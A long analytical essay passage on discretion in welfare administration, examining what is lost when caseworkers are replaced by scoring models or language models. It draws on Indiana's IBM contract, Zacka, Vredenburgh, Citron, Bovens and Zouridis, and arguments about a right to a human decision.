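New SNAP recipients in the IBM counties had incomes 8.9% lower than Wu and Meyer would otherwise have expected, so the system's extra trouble probably put off some better-off applicants too. But people leaving SNAP were also poorer, by 7.9%, and more likely to be disabled. Together, the two effects made the average SNAP recipient slightly needier. An official who saw only that average could have concluded that the system was targeting help better, when it was also pushing out poor and disabled people at renewal. Overpayments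 fell sharply in Indiana compared with the rest of the country, so some of the people who lost food stamps probably hadn't qualified for what they were getting.

Wu and Meyer can't separate the effect of losing caseworkers from the other problems that came with it. The phone lines were overwhelmed, and by early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents. Some call-centre workers were so far behind that they recommended refusals just to make their figures look more timely. A well-run call centre might have done much less damage. Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor elderly and disabled people, also fell by 2% to 3% in the IBM counties. IBM had nothing to do with that benefit, but local caseworkers may have been telling people about it, so the drop is a small hint that caseworkers themselves mattered.

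Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and brought back more face-to-face help. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still about 2% lower than it would have been without the contract.

The helper can do all of this without deciding the claim. In Norville, staff helped people apply for benefits and, when necessary, sent the finished applications to government offices for approval. An agency with a scoring model could employ people to do the same. But an agency that buys a model to save on salaries may not want to keep paying people to help claimants fill in forms. Helpers from outside the agency may also know less about what its officials will accept.

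### A mix of moral outlooks

Whether claimants get help and careful questions depends on the attitude of the person behind the desk. On Zacka's first morning in Norville, he had to tell people who had taken time off work that the office no longer saw anyone without an appointment. A man with two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka first felt sorry for the man, then wanted to put him in his place, and finally stared at him blankly and said he was just doing his job.

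Zacka describes three types of official, each stuck in one reaction to the pressures of the job. The caregiver concentrates on the client's needs, the enforcer on catching people who break the rules, and the indifferent official on getting through the queue. He calls these moral dispositions, meaning what officials tend to notice and feel, and how they understand their job, before they make any decision. He considers all three pathological. Officials are supposed to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful, and under pressure they make the job bearable by forgetting some of these duties.

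Zacka's remedy is for individual officials to keep a balanced view of the job, and for offices to employ people who strike that balance differently. Colleagues then irritate each other into noticing what they would otherwise miss. For example, an official who thinks a late form shows contempt for the rules has to hear from a colleague that the claimant's mother had just died.

Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, applies this idea to AI. She argues that the AI systems public agencies use tend to behave like Zacka's indifferent official, and that relying on them can leave an agency with too little variety in moral outlook. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

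1. An AI system in a public agency is often more like a frontline official than like a neutral tool or a policymaker, because it applies policy to particular people.
2. Anything that does this job has a moral disposition, or at least behaves as if it had one.
3. AI systems often behave like an indifferent official.
4. A public agency needs a variety of dispositions among those who apply its policies.
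5. Replacing many officials with copies of one system reduces that variety.

If all five are true, widespread use of AI can damage an agency even when each decision looks reasonable by itself.

The first step fits full automation well but fits DWP's Advances model less well, because an employee with her own disposition decides the requests that the model refers. The second step partly applies to a formula, even though a formula doesn't notice or feel anything. Its designers decided which facts would count and which mistakes would be worse, and those choices partly take the place of a person's noticing and feeling.

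The third step is the weakest. A fraud model that looks only for wrongdoing is closer to an enforcer, while the algorithm Hans de Zwart suggested in Amsterdam, to find people missing out on welfare, would be closer to a caregiver. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think that even "indifferent" may be too optimistic, because a system can be biased towards the interests of the company that supplies it. Vredenburgh could reply that all scoring models are indifferent in another way, since nothing a claimant says can change the score unless it changes an input. That seems right, but this indifference would be an improvement for some claimants, and a woman whose caseworker disapproves of her would probably prefer it.

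The fourth step also has a problem, because a claimant usually deals with one official. An office may contain every kind of outlook, but for her that variety only makes the result depend partly on chance. If an agency bought three models, one strict, one generous and one in between, and assigned claims to them at random, it would have plenty of variety, but nobody would think it an improvement. The benefit Zacka describes comes from officials arguing with each other and changing how they see their cases, which the three models wouldn't do.

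On the fifth step, Schmitz and Bryson object to counting AI systems as if each were a colleague with a personality. They think the real danger is worse, because an agency that automates may end up with too few people, too little variety among them and too little freedom to disagree. It may then struggle to get through a crisis or keep its knowledge when staff leave. They say only that this may happen, and they think an agency can avoid it by keeping enough staff and protecting their independence.

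Vredenburgh's conclusion holds best for an agency that automates most of its decisions and lets the staff go. An agency could preserve some of the useful disagreement among officials by having a varied group review sample cases and debate how the model should treat them. But there is little evidence that this disagreement improves decisions. Zacka did his fieldwork in one agency and studied how officials think and behave. He did not measure whether offices with more varied officials decide more claims correctly.

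### Objecting to a harmful policy

Officials who meet claimants often see the harm a policy does before the people who wrote it do. They can report it, and sometimes they can refuse to take part. Schmitz and Bryson, following Zacka, think a variety of outlooks among officials makes this more likely, because somebody in the office will be bothered by what the others have got used to.

In January 1963, officials in Alameda County, California, planned an early-morning search of the homes of women on welfare, looking for men whose presence might disqualify the women from benefits. Benny Parrish, a social worker, refused to take part, and the county fired him for insubordination. Four years later, the state's Supreme Court ruled that the searches were unconstitutional and that he had been entitled to refuse. He was unusual, though, and the county found other social workers to carry out the searches.

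Reporting a problem often achieves little. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was demanding money from people who didn't owe it. The government kept using averaged income as its only evidence of a debt until late 2019.

Letting officials refuse is also open to a democratic objection, because an official who can block a harsh policy can also block a generous one. The sociologist Max Weber thought a good civil servant should carry out an order he disagreed with as if it matched his own convictions, because voters can hold a government responsible only if its staff do what it decides. Schmitz and Bryson describe a trade-off between such faithful implementation and what they call stewardship, the long-term stability that a civil service provides as governments change. They worry that an agency that relies heavily on AI may be less able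 to resist extreme policies, including ones that a legitimate government has adopted.

Philosophers disagree about how much freedom officials should have to pursue aims of their own. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* (Vredenburgh 2023), a review of Chiara Cordelli's book on privatisation, argues that they should have more than Cordelli allows. Zacka mostly sets outright disobedience aside, because he is writing about policies fair enough for officials to carry out. His case for discretion therefore doesn't establish a right to refuse, and Parrish's defenders must also argue that the searches were illegal.

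An agency can detect harm without caseworkers who decide claims. Tribunals, auditors and advice charities see patterns of bad decisions, and a model's records might reveal a pattern sooner than a single official could. A caseworker's ability to refuse an order is harder to replace. Parrish could refuse because the county needed people to knock on doors. If software sends the demands for money, only the programmers and a few managers can refuse, and they probably never meet the people who receive the demands.

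### The case against discretion

The people who carried out the searches in Alameda County were caseworkers too. In the 1960s many American welfare officials had wide powers to investigate and judge how recipients lived, including whether a mother kept a "suitable home", whether she was seeing a man, and whether he ought to be supporting her children. Alabama stopped paying Sylvester Smith, a widow with four children, because a man visited her at weekends, although he wasn't the children's father and had nine children of his own. The US Supreme Court ruled against the state in 1968.

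The legal scholar Charles Reich attacked the night-time searches in a 1963 article. In "The New Property" (1964), he broadened his argument, observing that a growing share of people's wealth came from the government as benefits, jobs, licences and contracts. Ordinary property makes people independent because an owner can keep her house without pleasing anyone, but benefits made people dependent if officials could withhold them from those whose conduct they disliked. Reich therefore wanted the law to treat benefits such as unemployment insurance and public assistance as rights, with clear conditions and proper protection against losing them.

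Welfare recipients had reached similar conclusions from experience. With professional organisers, they ran the National Welfare Rights Organization, which campaigned for a guaranteed income. In New York City, caseworkers could approve special grants for items such as winter coats and beds, using lists of what a family needed to live at a minimum standard. Few families knew the lists existed. Campaigners handed out copies, thousands of people applied, and the cost rose so fast that in 1968 the city replaced the special grants with a flat payment. The old system had been affordable partly because caseworkers hadn't told people what they could ask for.

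Discretion can also be hard to see from outside. A case manager in Norville told Zacka to send her anyone without an appointment who he thought needed to see her. This gave him the power, on his first day, to decide who got help, and he quickly learned that he could hide it by claiming he was just doing his job. No claimant could have known that he had made a decision, let alone appealed against it.

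In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American expert on administrative law, thought that officials needed some discretion to do justice in individual cases but had far more than they needed. He proposed confining, structuring and checking it. In home care, confining discretion might mean a rule that nobody who lives alone and can't wash gets fewer than seven hours a week. Structuring it would mean publishing the factors that officials consider when setting hours above that minimum, along with their reasons in past cases. Checking it would mean having another official review the decision. Zacka agrees that such limits are necessary but says they mainly rule out certain decisions, so an official choosing between eight hours and twelve still needs good judgement.

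In Britain, Richard Titmuss defended a larger role for discretion. He was a social policy scholar and deputy chairman of the Supplementary Benefits Commission, which oversaw means-tested benefits. In "Welfare 'Rights', Law and Discretion" (1971), he argued that people should have a legal right to a basic income at published rates, and that officials should be able to add to it for exceptional needs. He thought that trying to write every need into law would lead to a "pathology of legalism", with rules multiplying and changing more slowly than people's lives. New York's flat payment gives his argument some support, since a family whose beds had worn out got no more than one of the same size whose beds were fine.

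Titmuss's case was weaker on secrecy. His officials worked from detailed instructions that the government didn't publish, so claimants couldn't tell whether an official was using judgement or following a rule they had never seen. In 1980 the British Parliament replaced much of the discretion over one-off payments with published regulations, and spending rose quickly. In 1988 it created a Social Fund, which restored officials' discretion within a fixed budget and gave much of the help as loans.

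The old distrust of caseworkers persists in arguments for AI. Bell (2021) writes in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that AI could in theory reduce the inconsistency and departures from policy that come from low-level officials' discretion. *Data dreams and the distrust of discretion* (2023) describes managers and consultants trying to introduce AI into a Danish municipality's employment services. They thought frontline employees' experience distorted political goals and served the employees' own interests. In Indiana, supporters of call centres argued partly that close relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud. One caseworker had worked with members of a church to steal $62,000 in food stamps and cash.

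The welfare-rights campaigners wanted recipients to know what they were owed and to be able to insist on it. They weren't asking for a scoring model. PIP's published points partly meet their demand, though a claimant may still have to argue about which description fits her. A learned model with secret weights doesn't meet it, even if whom she is dating has no effect on her score. An agency could also use such a model to choose whose home to search.

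Fixed entitlements don't guarantee that anyone will help people claim them. The legal scholar William Simon argued in 1983 that the lawyers who fought for strict rules had unintentionally helped replace social workers with clerks who processed paperwork. In Indiana's system, an extreme version of this, a family could meet every condition for food stamps and still lose them because of one missing document.

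An agency that adopts a scoring model could keep most of what discretion contributes if it were willing to pay for it separately:

| Contribution | Costs and risks | Could an agency get it without a caseworker deciding each claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a rule in an unforeseen case | Unjustified exceptions; different results for similar people | Largely, if staff can refer odd cases to someone with the power to depart from the rule |
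| Finding out what the form doesn't ask | Staff time; intrusive questions | Yes, if what the interviewer learns reaches someone who can act on it |
| Helping people to claim | Salaries; occasional collusion in fraud | Yes, through advisers inside or outside the agency |
| A mix of moral outlooks | Results that depend on which official handles the claim | Partly, if varied staff review cases together, though the evidence is thin |
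| Reporting a harmful policy | Senior officials may ignore the warning | Yes, through tribunals, auditors and advisers |
| Refusing to carry it out | Officials may also obstruct good policies | Mostly not, because refusal only works if the policy depends on the people who refuse |

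## Where discretion goes when caseworkers lose it, and whether AI can exercise it

Until the mid-1960s, Dutch officials had wide discretion over student grants. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. But the officials also knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing.

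*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over this work in stages. By the early 1980s, officials mostly just pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms, and a person considered an application only if the student objected to the result. Later the students entered their own details, so the agency needed fewer clerks too.

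Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved from the officials to the system's designers. The designers had to decide what vague terms in the law meant and which definitions the computer would use. A court later rejected their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. An official who misread those rules would have affected only the students whose cases he handled, but the designers' interpretation applied to everyone.

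The argument is about large agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases, not work like teaching or nursing. Many benefits are administered this way. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer made 77% of the decisions on Dutch child benefit applications in 2014. Civil servants decided the rest, including possible frauds and cases with an international element.

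### Four choices in one model

At the council that checks every housing claim with a score above 6, a manager chose what the score should predict. She picked any mistake in a claim, but she could have picked only mistakes over £500, or cases where the council had paid a family too little. An analyst chose which facts count, and included moving house because the database recorded it. A contractor set the threshold, which implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be, though perhaps nobody thought about it.

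Let p be the chance that a claim contains a mistake, m the harm of missing one, and h the harm of checking a claim that has nothing wrong with it. A check does more good than harm if:

p × m > (1 − p) × h, which means m/h > (1 − p)/p

In the council's model, a score of 7 means a 12% chance of a mistake, or about 7 needless checks for each mistake found. A score of 6 means a chance of just under 5%, or about 20 needless checks for each mistake found. If the council could afford to check both but checks only the 7s, it is acting as if missing a mistake were between 7 and 20 times as bad as a needless check. That might be right, but few councillors would know they held this view.

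A caseworker who picks claims to check makes the same four choices, usually without noticing, and a colleague may make them differently. When designers make the choices once for everybody, other people can read them, argue about them and vote on them, whereas students could not have voted on the department head's opinion of cars. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research on similar agencies, which found that decisions followed the law much better when software fully supported them.

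The disadvantage is that designers make their choices without seeing the cases. Bovens and Zouridis give the example of Dutch speeding fines. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. After the government automated the fines, the law no longer allowed this. Bovens and Zouridis call this digital rigidity, and think that ignoring someone's circumstances can be as arbitrary as an official's prejudice. They also found that nobody had openly debated whether these changes were desirable.

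Whether it helps to move discretion from caseworkers to system designers depends largely on whether people outside the design team can see and change the designers' choices. Bovens and Zouridis want parliaments to review how designers translate laws into software, and agencies to publish their decision trees. They also want hardship clauses, which let officials depart from the rules when the result is plainly unjust. But publishing choices doesn't give officials a mandate to make them. Amsterdam disclosed how Smart Check worked, but officials still chose its measure of fairness among themselves. The problem may be growing. According to Zouridis and colleagues, teams of engineers now propose a stream of small changes instead of building one large system, and data analysts have wide freedom to decide which kinds of case count as risky.

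### Policy made in code

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, shows how programmers can make policy without meaning to. Colorado launched a new computer system for benefits in September 2004. Over the next two and a half years, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised, and the state took about two years to fix it. Some rules wrongly gave people benefits, such as food stamps for college students who worked too few hours to qualify. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 3% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%.

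Citron thinks such errors are likely because programmers rarely know much about benefits policy and find yes-or-no questions easiest to code. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit without the exceptions. That would create a new rule that applied to everyone, although American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it.

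Most of this criticism concerns how well the systems perform. Citron suggests that independent policy experts write test cases with known answers, and that agencies run them before launch and after every change. She also wants agencies to publish the code. But Colorado's system also included a question about whether food stamp applicants were beggars, and no test case could determine whether that was a fair reading of the law. Citron couldn't find out whether a programmer or an official had come up with the question.

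A learned model is harder to check in this way. An expert can look up whether a cancer patient qualifies for Medicaid, but no statute sets how many points a claimant should get for moving house. To control such a model, elected politicians need to approve what it predicts and how it weighs different errors, since there may be no correct answers to test it against.

Software can make policy even when an official has the last word. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* argues that a program that officials must use may work like a binding rule if it makes other lawful results harder to reach. *The Automated Administrative State* raises a broader worry about legitimacy. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to respond expertly to changing conditions, and relying on software with unintelligible results weakens that justification.

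### Do officials feel their discretion shrink?

If discretion moves to designers, officials should notice that they have less of it. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, 82 of whom used the INSPECT system. These 82 entered what they had seen on a visit, and the system produced a verdict, which could include a fine. They needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

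The inspectors answered a survey question about whether working with the agency's enforcement policy felt like "a harness in which I cannot easily move". Those who used INSPECT reported slightly less discretion, but using it accounted for about 1% of the variation in the answers. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Users also reported applying rules more strictly and paying more attention to other people's opinions, though the evidence for the latter was weaker. Feeling less free didn't explain either difference.

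Perhaps the system influenced inspectors without making them feel constrained. If so, asking officials whether they still have discretion isn't a very good way to find out. But the evidence is limited. The researchers didn't assign inspectors to the system at random, so its users may have been stricter to begin with. Food inspectors also deal with businesses rather than people who need money for rent. The government stopped developing INSPECT a few months after the survey because it cost too much and was badly managed.

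Officials may also keep discretion that managers can't see. Zouridis and colleagues describe a Dutch study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that staff still had room for interpretation after automation, but the technology concealed it. In Colorado, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get round the system's errors, and officials published nearly 6,000 pages of workarounds. The records would have shown the computer deciding those claims, but not that caseworkers had shaped its decisions by entering false data.

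Goldsmith and Yang expect AI to give officials more discretion. In *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024), they call Bovens and Zouridis's concern "understandable but imprecise". They think that AI can do routine work, leaving officials more time for difficult cases, and that managers can use it to check that officials treat similar people alike. Their later paper, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2026), argues that AI redistributes discretion among officials, managers and citizens.

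This is possible, but the argument is mostly conceptual, and it assumes that the agency keeps its staff. Closer monitoring could also discourage exceptions. A caseworker who knows that software compares her with her colleagues may hesitate to be the only one who approves a claim, even when she is right.

### Can a machine exercise discretion?

Citron's argument that policies requiring human discretion "cannot be automated" fairly describes Colorado's system, but it doesn't fit a language model. Citron reasons that software fixes in advance what happens for any set of facts, and many writers have assumed that some decisions must stay with people because machines can't judge. A language model is software that learns to read and write ordinary language by training on huge amounts of text. It can read a letter about a broken boiler, ask how long the house has been cold and explain why the answer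 matters, although no programmer wrote a rule about boilers.

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), Young, Bullock and Lecy use "artificial discretion" for cases where AI supports or replaces an official's discretion. They count any task that requires a non-trivial decision as discretionary, and compare AI with people according to how specific the task is and how complex the conditions are. They expect AI to handle more cases, cost less and sometimes decide better, but they have serious concerns about equity, whether managers could control it, and whether it would be politically acceptable.

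Their definition describes what a system does and leaves open what it is entitled to do. A visitor to a benefits office might judge a claim very well, but she would have no authority to decide it. Showing that a machine can judge would therefore answer only part of the objection.

### Tests on discretionary cases

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, gave language models questionnaires that homeless households in St. Louis had answered between 2021 and 2024. The models compared two households at a time and chose which should get transitional housing and which should get emergency shelter. The researchers used these choices to rank all the households, then compared the ranking with those from official scores, including the VI-SPDAT, and with what caseworkers had done.

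The same model produced different rankings on different runs, and the rankings also differed between models and from the official scores. The models were worse than the official scores at predicting caseworkers' decisions, which the scores themselves did not predict very well. In a simpler test with ten pairs of households, the models' choices were broadly similar to those of ordinary people.

The changes between runs are the most serious result, because consistency is one of the main reasons to use a model. An agency could reduce them by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The model's disagreement with the VI-SPDAT is less serious, since the tool's own developer wants cities to phase it out. The instructions may have caused some of the trouble. They described the two services and explained that transitional housing was scarce, but they didn't specify whether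 to favour the neediest households or those who would benefit most, which a new caseworker would probably have asked.

The other study comes from child welfare. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that was worried about staying involved with some families for too long. They used a language model, Llama 3.1, to find caseworkers' notes that were relevant to the goals in a family's plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger, and compared its answers with their own labels. The model could help staff see whether a case was progressing, but it missed developments that took social work training to recognise, which were the ones staff most wanted help with.

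The paper concludes that language models "cannot and should not" replace frontline decisions. One older model's failure doesn't establish that they cannot, and the claim that they should not needs an argument that would hold even if a newer model succeeded. Both studies ran their models locally to protect confidential records, which ruled out the strongest commercial systems. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so these failures are weak evidence of how a system an agency could buy today would perform.

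Successes need the same scrutiny. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, describes understaffed American state agencies experimenting with AI for benefits. One agency claimed that its system had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Clearing a backlog shows that the system is fast, but a fast system can still decide claims wrongly.

A better test would give a current model the law, the agency's priorities and the whole file, then repeat each case with the same facts in different words. If a woman gets 12 hours of care when an adviser writes her letter and eight when she writes it herself, the model is partly rewarding good writing. Human officials may do this too, so they should take the same test.

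### Objections that a better system would and wouldn't remove

If a model passes and the council that provides home care lets it decide claims, some objections to fixed scores would be much weaker. The model could detect that a claimant recorded as having no foot problems is an amputee, and request details of circumstances that the form leaves out. It could apply all the exceptions to a three-month limit without a programmer having to translate them into code. It could also give reasons in plain language, although claimants may be owed more than a plausible explanation.

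But a system that can consider anything also brings back old objections to discretion, since it could take into account whom a mother is dating, as officials in Alabama did. The council could forbid that, but would also need to check that the model wasn't inferring this from other details in her letter.

Uniformity would also remain a problem, as Vredenburgh warned. Even if the model made no more mistakes than caseworkers, its mistakes might mostly affect one group, such as people whose illnesses come and go. The council could correct these mistakes all at once, but it would have to discover the pattern first.

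Democratic control would become easier in one way, because the council could write the model's instructions in ordinary English, which councillors can read much more easily than code. But it would become harder where the instructions left a question open. If they don't specify whether choir practice is a need, the answer depends on how a company trained the model, and the company's staff probably never considered the question. Some of the council's discretion would then have moved to the company, further away than Bovens and Zouridis described. When the company releases a new version, the answer might change without anyone at the council deciding it should, and the council would still have to say who was responsible.

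The council could adapt Citron's test cases to deal with this. It could keep a few hundred sample claims, run them through each new version of the model and ask councillors to decide the important ones whose result had changed. This would give councillors some control over policy, but they still wouldn't know how the model would treat a claim unlike any in the sample.

### Who decides what to standardise

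Anastasopoulos argues that choosing which decisions to standardise is a constitutional question as well as a technical one, because it affects whether citizens can ask for individual consideration and whether an accountable official has to give them reasons. He would keep decisions that involve fairness, equity or rights under human control. AI could support the officials who make them, in what he calls a "centaur" model.

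Citron reports that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. People's entitlements then depended partly on what was easy to program. Language models could reduce the pressure to choose policies this way, because they can apply a vague standard such as "reasonable help" without anyone first turning it into yes-or-no questions.

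That makes Anastasopoulos's question more urgent. When machines couldn't apply vague standards, decisions that depended on those standards stayed with people by default, and legislators didn't have to say why. Now legislators would have to choose whether to leave those decisions to people.

His test is too broad to settle that choice for them, since almost every benefit decision involves rights or fairness, even checking a child's age for Child Benefit. A narrower test is whether the law already determines what the claimant should get. If it does, software can apply it, with a way to correct mistakes. If it doesn't, as with choir practice, legislators could write a rule about such cases or say who may decide them.

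## Whether claimants are owed a decision by a human

Legislators could assign claims to the best decision-maker, which might one day be a model. But some people think a claimant is owed a decision by a human even if a machine would decide her case more accurately.

The objection in principle to automated decisions needs to specify when a human must be involved, because people take part in every such decision, if only by designing the model. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that any model would therefore satisfy a right to some human involvement. In his view, the right means something only if it requires human judgement after the model has classified the claimant. For a woman who can't pay her rent, it would not be enough that an engineer had thought about people like her when designing the model two years earlier.

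### Judging a claimant on her own merits

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, distinguishes individual justice, which means assessing each person on their own merits, from consistency and from fairness between groups. A model could treat similar people consistently and pass every bias test without providing individual justice. Binns argues that only human judgement can provide it, because models generalise from earlier cases.

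But people generalise too, as Schauer has argued. A caseworker who believes a claimant because she answers without hesitating is relying on experience of other people, so if individual justice means never generalising, nobody can provide it.

A narrower version of the argument is stronger. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, describes a pedestrian hit by a ride-sharing car. In one case, a witness who is right 80% of the time says the car was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, yet courts are much more willing to rely on the witness. Geddes's reason is that if market share were enough to establish liability, Uber would end up paying for Lyft's accidents, and Lyft would have little incentive to improve its safety record. Similarly, suppose you buy a ticket to a concert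 that 99% of the audience got into without paying. If a court convicts you because of the 99%, buying the ticket made no difference to the outcome.

Suppose 95% of benefit claimants with a certain pattern of addresses and bank transfers are defrauding the council. If the council treats the pattern as proof, it punishes the honest 5% for what the others did, and declaring all their income would not have protected them. A payslip showing undeclared wages is better evidence, even if payslips are also misleading 5% of the time, because it normally exists only if the claimant did the work.

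Huq accepts that there is such a difference but thinks it matters mainly for deterrence, which is the state's concern and not the individual's. This seems to overlook an honest claimant's interest in being able to stay out of trouble by being honest.

Still, the objection is to using evidence about a group against an individual. It applies equally to a caseworker who stops a payment because "they're all at it on that estate", but not to a computer that compares a claimant's declaration with her payslip. The argument supports a rule that a score may prompt a check but must not be treated as proof of fraud. It is much weaker when a council is deciding how many hours of care someone needs, because nobody is accusing her of anything.

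A model could also make more allowance for unusual people. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a data-driven rule by how individualised it is, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. Under that approach, a council would need much more certainty to stop paying someone's rent than to ask for a missing document. Software could follow this approach by making no decision when its prediction was too uncertain.

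Binns also warns that when human judgement is added to an automated system, people may not get equal amounts of it. If caseworkers check only borderline scores, for instance, applicants with low scores get no individual consideration.

### Being heard before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New Yorkers challenged how the city stopped welfare payments. The city gave seven days' notice and let people object in writing, but they could get a proper hearing only after the money had stopped. The US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while she waited. The city also had to tell her its reasons, let her speak and question the witnesses against her, and let her bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and explain it.

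The court didn't think letters were an adequate substitute for a hearing in person, since many recipients couldn't write well enough to argue their case. It also wouldn't rely on caseworkers to present a recipient's side, because they had usually gathered the evidence against her. The best-known American case on the right to be heard therefore protects claimants from caseworkers as well as from the rest of the bureaucracy.

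In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court decided that the government could stop disability benefits without holding a hearing first. It weighed what the claimant stood to lose, how many mistakes a hearing would prevent, and what hearings would cost the government. Disability decisions relied heavily on doctors' written reports, so the court expected a hearing to add less than it would in a welfare case. By this reasoning, a model that made very few mistakes would weaken the case for a hearing, and the objection to automation would depend on how well the model performed.

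The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in "The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure" (2011) that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a dangerous animal or a derelict house, because a person has her own view of what she did and how the rule applies to her. If officials are about to impose a serious loss on her, ignoring that view treats her as a thing to be managed. She is therefore owed a hearing even if she will lose, and even if the official could have predicted everything she said.

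Huq doubts that the law protects participation for its own sake, and points out that criminal defendants usually speak through lawyers. He also doubts that people always feel more respected by a human. An interview can mean having a powerful stranger examine your failings and perhaps dislike you. He mentions a therapy chatbot, Woebot, whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. A PIP claimant who has to explain how she manages on the toilet might well prefer to tell a computer. That is a good reason to let claimants choose, but not to refuse a hearing to those who want one.

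Language models make this harder, because a claimant can now tell her story to software that generates sensible questions and changes its output based on her replies. If hearings are meant to prevent mistakes, this could be enough. It may not satisfy Waldron, who wants the decision-maker to pay attention to the claimant's point of view, and people disagree about whether software pays attention to anything. A council can't settle that question, but it doesn't need to if it provides a person whenever a claimant could lose the money she lives on.

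The argument doesn't require a person to make the first decision. A council could use a model to propose stopping a payment, and keep paying the claimant until after a hearing. A claimant also doesn't need a hearing when the council gives her everything she asked for.

### A decision-maker who could be in the claimant's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be open to the same kind of decision themselves. Jurors, for example, know that they could one day be defendants. Software can't be a defendant, so they conclude that it shouldn't judge people until it can, however accurate it is. This argument doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect the common defence of human judgement, that humans catch mistakes machines miss,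 to weaken as machines improve.

The idea that decision-makers should be able to swap places with the people they judge was developed for criminal juries, and it fits benefit offices less well. A caseworker on a modest salary might easily lose her job and have to claim. British tribunals that hear PIP appeals have traditionally included a member with experience of disability, alongside a judge and a doctor. But an official can't become someone who has been disabled since birth, and a citizen is unlikely to need a benefit for refugees. If officials had to meet this requirement, many of today's caseworkers would have to stop deciding claims.

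Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable because of what it achieves. It may be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges, if something else can serve the same purpose. Role reversal presumably encourages restraint, since people who may have to face a rule have a reason to keep it bearable. A council could encourage some of the same restraint by running its fraud model on councillors' expenses. That would expose the people who approved the model to its mistakes, which might do more good than exposing a junior caseworker who had no say in it.

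Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later added, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that mercy is central to a humane legal system, that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already pointed out that it is difficult to base a right on mercy because nobody is entitled to it.

Mercy is also the wrong thing to offer most claimants. A woman who meets the conditions for a benefit should get the money because she is entitled to it, as the American welfare-rights campaigners insisted. Mercy has more of a place when the rules go against someone, such as a widower who owes the council £900 because he didn't report a change during his wife's last illness. Someone should have the power to cancel that debt. But this would justify a human decision about some debts, not about every claim.

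### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that public bodies must be able to explain their decisions because they have power over people. Power threatens people's freedom and equality even when officials use it for good ends, so officials must also be entitled to use it and must use it in the right way. The public must be able to tell whether they meet these requirements.

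Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 residents to be litter constables by a secret computer draw that leaves no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town did choose him, but nobody can find that out, and Lazar thinks the constable has no authority over you. A benefits system whose workings nobody could discover would have the same defect, even if it decided every claim correctly.

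In Lazar's view, officials owe explanations to the political community at least as much as to the claimant. An ordinary competent citizen should be able to learn what rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, who approved it, and whether a trivial change in the facts would reverse its results. Citizens don't need to follow every calculation. For Robodebt, it would have been enough for them to learn that officials were treating averaged income as proof of debt.

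One reply is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. But a patient can refuse the drug, while a claimant can't refuse the model and still get her rent paid. Huq replies instead that governments often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for instance, turns away most appeals without saying why. He adds that a model does have reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose what it should predict and from which facts.

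Those reasons help the public only if the public can see them. A council can publish a score with four items and explain each one. A secret fraud model fails Lazar's test however accurate it is, even if it only chooses whose claim to check. Agencies may worry that publishing the weights would help fraudsters. They could let independent auditors inspect the weights instead, but citizens would then have to trust the auditors. This objection therefore applies to more models than any other objection of principle. It doesn't favour caseworkers, though, because an official who follows private hunches also fails the test, while a one-page decision tree passes.

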